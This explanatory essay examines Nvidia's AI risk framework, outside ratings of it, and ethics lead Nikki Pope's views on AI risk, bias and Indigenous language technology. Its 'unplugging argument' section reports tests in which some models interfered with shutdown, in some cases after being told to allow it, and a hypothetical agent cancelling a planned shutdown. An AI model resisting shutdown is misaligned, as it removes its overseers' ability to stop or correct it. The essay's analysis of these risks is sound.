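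In these reports the committee only advises. But Simkin and colleagues say that an independent committee, such as the AI Ethics Committee, must approve the detailed assessment of an MR5 model, which would let that committee stop a release by withholding approval. This power probably matters little at present, because Nvidia says it isn't developing frontier models, but the committee might still have to decide on an agent that acts without user approval. Nvidia could also use another committee, since the AI Ethics Committee is only given as an example. The AI Ethics Committee's members come from inside the company, so "independent" can only mean independent of the team that built the model.

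Simkin and colleagues also refer to separate risk management teams with the authority to intervene in development timelines and product launches. This is the clearest statement that someone at Nvidia can delay a model because of risk. They don't identify the teams or say whether Pope's office includes them, and they give no example of a delayed or canceled release. Such cases may exist, since a company has little reason to publicize a model it held back. Without an example, it is hard to know how the authority works when a launch date is close.

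### The human rights check

A product can pass every technical test and still help someone violate human rights. The interdisciplinary team that checks new products against Nvidia's Human Rights Policy might catch such a product. Unlike the model ratings, this check could also apply to chips and other hardware.

Nvidia describes the team in its FY24 and FY25 reports but not in the FY26 passage on product due diligence. That passage covers responsible design, tools that customers can use to make products safer, and support for reducing risks, "including those related to human rights". The team may still exist, since companies often shorten these reports. But the omission is oddly timed, because Nvidia's recent human rights assessment had singled out responsible product use, which the team checks for.

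### Outside ratings

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nvidia got 16% overall, level with xAI and ahead of only three companies.

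| Area | Nvidia | Median | Highest company score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 14% | 16% | 32% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 14% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 23% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 16% | 18% | 34% |

Risk analysis was Nvidia's worst area, despite the scoring formula. The criteria for this area include an explicit limit on the risk a company will accept, and a commitment to pause if its safeguards can't keep a model within that limit. Nvidia's formula produces a score between 1 and 64, but Simkin and colleagues don't set a score at which the company would refuse to release a model. They mention mechanisms to pause development "when necessary", which leaves the decision open.

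Nvidia beat the median only in governance, but it was not among the four companies that Stelling and colleagues credited with having an executive risk officer or a similar role. Nvidia's paper lists Pope as an author but doesn't mention her position. Stelling and colleagues considered only the frameworks, so the inventory, the dashboard and the model cards could not raise Nvidia's score. They acknowledge that this approach may underrate a company with good internal practices and sparse documentation.

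There are other reasons to treat the scores with some caution. The criteria are deliberately ambitious, and no company scored above 34%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the AI company G42, which came third. Still, Simkin and colleagues cite earlier SaferAI work as a source for their own risk levels, so Nvidia evidently takes SaferAI's approach seriously. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that Nvidia could do much better by adopting existing practices.

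A later study of seven developers other than Nvidia bears on how far readers can rely on such documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the important changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 64% of the important changes and omitted 30% entirely.

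Nvidia promises to review and update its framework regularly, but the document has no version number or list of changes. The company says it published a paper on frontier AI risk in FY25, which ended in January 2025, while the current document applies from August 2025. Readers can't tell from the document whether Nvidia published it well before it took effect or whether it replaced an earlier text.

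## What Pope has said about AI risk and ethics

Pope gave the fullest account of her views in a 2024 conversation on Tech'ed Up with Niki Christoff. She was not stating company policy, and Nvidia's written policy goes further than she did on some subjects.

Less is recorded of what she said in her other appearances. On a Deloitte podcast in November 2021, she discussed how AI ethics differs between industries, according to Podchaser's *Multi-lens technology ethics with NVIDIA's Nikki Pope* (2021). In 2024 she joined a panel on bias, intellectual property and open-source models at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, but the summary in Futurum Group's *AI in Context* (2024) doesn't attribute points to individual speakers. Her 2025 GTC panel was about regulation, safety and security, according to Nvidia's *Navigating Critical Challenges in AI Governance* (2025). She spoke at GTC again in March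 2026, and Nvidia's *Hear From Industry Visionaries That Were at GTC 2026* (2026) lists her as senior director of AI and Legal Ethics.

### Existential threats to one person

In debates about AI, an existential threat usually means something that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Pope told Christoff that the meaning depends on "where you are and who you are." Her main example is a Detroit man whom police arrested in front of his wife and children after facial recognition software misidentified him. By her account, he went to jail, had a heart attack and lost his job. She called that an existential threat because it threatened the existence of his family. She also mentioned a single mother who can't get a fair mortgage decision because the lender's AI learned from biased data.

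Pope didn't name the man. The arrest resembles that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, after a facial recognition search wrongly linked him to a theft. Pope's account is the only source for the heart attack and the lost job, and she may have combined details from more than one case. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based only on a facial recognition result.

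Other specialists share her concern. Toju Duke, a former manager of Google's responsible AI program, said in The Record's *Trying to wring the bias out of AI algorithms* that facial recognition still had trouble with minorities nearly five years after a US standards agency reported the problem. The AI ethics researcher Renée Cummings told Fortune (2024) that data can lack "critical pieces of the stories that need to be told." She was discussing predictive policing, which is close to the bail and sentencing tools Pope studied before joining Nvidia.

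Pope has good grounds for wanting to address these harms now. But she also said she doesn't have in mind "humanity 10, 15, 20, 50 years from now," and wrongful arrests aren't evidence of how likely a later catastrophe is. Someone who worries about human extinction can agree with everything she says about Detroit, but would add that Detroit could change its rules after a wrongful arrest, whereas nobody could correct an extinction.

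The best argument for her priorities is that existing harms are easier to fix. A city can identify a man it wrongly arrested, find the error and change the procedure. Designing a remedy for a system that doesn't exist yet is much harder. That makes her priorities sensible for a small office with limited time, but it isn't enough to dismiss the larger risk.

Nvidia's policy only partly reflects Pope's concern about facial recognition. Nvidia rates its own biometric models as high risk, but its customer terms don't prohibit a police force from using an unreliable system where the law allows it.

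Pope also raised voice cloning as a present danger, and her views on it are closer to the company's. She approves of James Earl Jones's agreement to let Disney keep using his voice for Darth Vader, because he gave permission. As an example of misuse, she describes a scammer who clones a grandson's voice and asks for $5,000 to get him out of jail. In her 2024 post for Nvidia, she told developers to check for consent before using someone's voice. The post also mentions company research on detecting when someone has animated another person's likeness without permission. Detection could help expose a fake video after it appears, but it may not help a grandparent who has to decide during a phone call.

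### The unplugging argument

Pope has a second reason for discounting a threat to humanity. She told Christoff that she doesn't see how one could arise "if all you have to do is unplug the computer." This is a fair point about a program on one machine whose operator notices the problem and is free to act. The usual replies concern systems that don't meet one of these conditions.

The best-known reply is that an AI system may have a reason to avoid shutdown. For example, if a company tells an AI agent to keep a website running and lets it edit the server's settings, the agent might cancel a planned shutdown because it would interrupt the website. The agent wouldn't have to be conscious or afraid to do this, though Pope and Christoff treated the fear of AI as a product of films about sentient machines.

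Researchers have tested whether models resist shutdown by giving them a task and then letting them learn that a shutdown is coming. Some models have interfered with the shutdown, in certain cases after being explicitly told to allow it. These tests are artificial, and the results vary with the model and the wording of the instructions. It is hard to tell whether a model was trying to preserve itself or just to finish the task, though the motive may matter little to an operator, since the off switch failed either way. Changing a script in a test is far easier than staying online against a determined operator, and the tests don't establish whether models will ever be able to do that.

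Dependence on AI is a separate problem. In its fiscal 2026 sustainability report, Nvidia (2026) calls AI "infrastructure, like electricity and the internet" and predicts that every company will use it. If that happens, hospitals and banks may be unable to turn off a faulty system without seriously harming the people who rely on it. They would need to have a backup and to have kept the staff who know how to use it.

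There may also be no single computer to unplug, since Nvidia can't switch off copies of its models that people have already downloaded. Someone who wants to use one of those copies for an attack has no reason to switch it off.

Nvidia's framework, which Pope co-wrote, treats that last danger as serious. Its hazards for frontier models include cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The framework came out after the podcast, so she may have changed her mind. Or she may see deliberate misuse as a separate question from whether a machine could escape human control, which the framework does not list as a hazard.

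Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also objected to some talk of AI danger. "Warning is good, scaring is less good," he said at GTC in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). Pope's complaint is different because she wants people to worry about other harms. Nvidia makes money when more people use AI, which is a reason to examine both statements carefully but doesn't make either wrong.

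### Whether models think

Pope wants people to stop describing AI as if it were human. She told Christoff that nobody talks with ChatGPT. A user enters a prompt, and the model, which is "not thinking," responds by predicting one word after another. She prefers to compare AI with a toaster, whose dial you adjust if the toast burns. She also rejects the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements, because only humans hallucinate, and says instead that models create incorrect information. She added that anyone who knew her at Nvidia would laugh to hear her say this, which suggests a personal campaign more than a company rule. By contrast, Nvidia's fiscal 2026 report refers to "reasoning agents that plan, use tools, and act."

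Her advice is useful because people who think of a chatbot as a wise friend may trust it too much, and talk of what an AI "decided" can distract from the people who built it and chose its training data. But the habit is hard to break, even for Pope. In the same interview, she worried about AI that doesn't "understand" Swahili, and in June 2024 she told Kellogg that she sometimes looked up and saw "robots talking to each other."

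Her account of how language models work is correct but incomplete. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. This description covers the form of the output but little of the calculation behind it. If a text contains an unfamiliar sum, for example, the most reliable way to predict the next number is to do the arithmetic. Developers also train many recent models by rewarding correct final answers, so those models do more than imitate the text they learned from.

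People still disagree about whether this amounts to reasoning. Skeptics point to models that solve a familiar problem but fail when someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter, which suggests that the models learned what the problem looks like and not how to solve it. Other researchers have examined the calculations inside models and found intermediate steps, such as identifying the state a city is in before naming that state's capital. Both findings can be true, because a model may work through one problem and rely on a shortcut for the next.

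The toaster comparison is now a poor guide to what AI can do. By late 2026 models could complete programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. They had also found mathematical proofs that other software could check step by step, and because the proofs were new, the models couldn't have copied them from their training data. These results show that a system can predict text and still be extremely capable, and capability matters most for the risks in the previous section. Pope may still be right that models aren't conscious and don't think as people do, since the results don't show otherwise.

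Pope's replacement for "hallucination", "incorrect information", loses a useful distinction. Engineers generally use "hallucination" for a fluent claim with no basis, such as a citation to a court case that never happened. "Incorrect information" also includes an outdated address or an arithmetic error, which may need a different fix. "Unsupported claim" would avoid the comparison with humans and keep most of the meaning.

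### The CEO test and bias

Pope told Kellogg that the people who build a machine can build their biases into it, though many people assume a machine can't be biased. She gave Christoff an example from the early days of AI image generators, when she typed "American company CEO" into one and got four middle-aged white men. When she added "diverse", the men had different hair colors. Further attempts produced three white men and one Asian man, but never a woman or a Black person.

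She said that by 2024 the first prompt would produce one woman among the four CEOs, and that this was right because 25% of American CEOs are women. That percentage depends on which companies one counts, and women ran only about one in ten Fortune 500 companies that year.

This was an informal test with a handful of images, and Pope didn't name the generator. It illustrates the problem well but can't show how common it was. It also conflicts somewhat with her remark that machines can only do "what we asked them to do." She asked repeatedly for diversity and didn't get it, because the training data influenced the images more than her requests did.

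Pope also applied two standards without separating them, that images of CEOs should match the actual share of women among CEOs and that training data should represent the community that will use the model. About half the users of an image generator might be women, so the second standard could require two women in every four pictures. Nvidia's nondiscrimination principle doesn't specify which standard to use.

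Pope suggested that developers collect more representative data or add guardrails afterwards. The program has done some work of this kind. For example, employees from underrepresented groups volunteer to test new products for bias.

### Languages and Te Hiku Media

Pope told Christoff that AI works well in only a few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, such as English, Mandarin and Spanish. She is most worried about medicine. If an AI system that recommends treatment doesn't work in Swahili, it can't safely help a Swahili speaker with a problem in her pregnancy. Translating from a dictionary isn't enough, because it misses slang and local expressions that a doctor may need for a diagnosis. Pope has relatives in Cajun country in Louisiana and in the Gullah Geechee communities of South Carolina, and says she can't follow half of what they say even though they speak English.

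This gap has since narrowed somewhat. ChatGPT now writes fluent Māori, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Pam (2026) reposted as *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values*, although only 4.3% of New Zealanders speak it fluently. But the chatbot writes the standard form that schools teach and broadcasters use, so a speaker of a regional variety could still meet the problem Pope described.

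Her model for a better approach is Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that built its own speech recognition system. Pope called it a company, but RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, describes it as a charitable organization that belongs to five Māori tribes in the country's far north. Te Hiku already had the community elders' trust, and people contributed by telling stories and reading articles aloud. It used an app to collect more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days, according to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It also had 3,500 hours of partly labeled audio from native speakers.

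The system transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy, Lee reported in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post on Nvidia's blog. Accuracy drops to 82% when speakers mix languages, according to the same *IEEE Spectrum* article, which Telkom University (2026) reposted. This is a significant weakness for everyday use because many Māori speakers switch to English within a conversation.

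Pope cares less about the system's accuracy than about who controls it. Te Hiku licenses the system to others and returns the revenue to the community, and she says this is what "democratizing AI" means to her. The license is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship. Pope thinks it would be "presumptuous" for a technology company to assume it knows what such a community needs.

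Te Hiku still depends on outside support. The New Zealand government is funding Te Hiku's larger language project, Papa Reo, for seven years from 2020. Nvidia supplied GPUs, according to radioinfo Asia's *Preserving Māori language through AI*, and Te Hiku built the system with Nvidia's software. Pope didn't mention this support in the interview. It doesn't undermine Te Hiku's control of its data, but it makes her example partly a story about a successful Nvidia partner. It also makes the example harder to copy, because most small language communities have neither seven years of public funding nor a chipmaker's help.

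Papa Reo may lower that cost. It is meant to let smaller Indigenous communities create their own speech tools, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. People in Hawaii are already using Te Hiku's experience to adapt a speech model to their language.

Arianna Legovini, who directs the World Bank's development impact group, described a different approach in Dailymotion's *The Deliberate Algorithm*. For a project in Nigeria, her team adapted an existing language model to the way Nigerians write and used it to find people spreading hate speech online. Nigerian influencers then sent those people friendlier messages, and in experiments the spread of hate speech fell by 20% to 30%. An outside institution can therefore do useful work in a local language if it works with local people. But a government could use similar software to find its critics, which is a good reason to share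 Pope's concern about who controls it.

Nvidia's program only partly follows Pope's views on language. Pope described a group of interested colleagues who were organizing to help communities build their own AI, which she presented as a passion project, not as company policy. The company is also helping to build a dataset of American Sign Language with the American Society for Deaf Children. It will be public, so the community will have less control over its use than Te Hiku has over its recordings. Nvidia tested its recent Nemotron models for bias only in English.

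### Regulation and lawsuits

Pope's most recent public remarks, at GTC in March 2026, were mainly about law. She expected governments to move from writing AI rules to enforcing them over the following year, according to longform.social's *AI regulations are already out of date* (2026). She said it was still unclear what the EU would enforce under its AI Act. About a week later, the European Parliament voted to delay parts of the act, which supported her point about uncertainty more than her forecast of enforcement.

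Pope expected more AI rules from US states but no federal regulation soon. She also expected people who say AI has harmed them to continue suing its makers under product liability law. Minesh Tanna, a lawyer at Simmons & Simmons, argued at the same conference that such suits compensate victims and deter companies from causing harm.

Liability suits require a particular person with a particular injury, so they work well for the harms that Pope puts first. They would do less to prevent a catastrophe. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a claim larger than that gives it no further reason to be careful.
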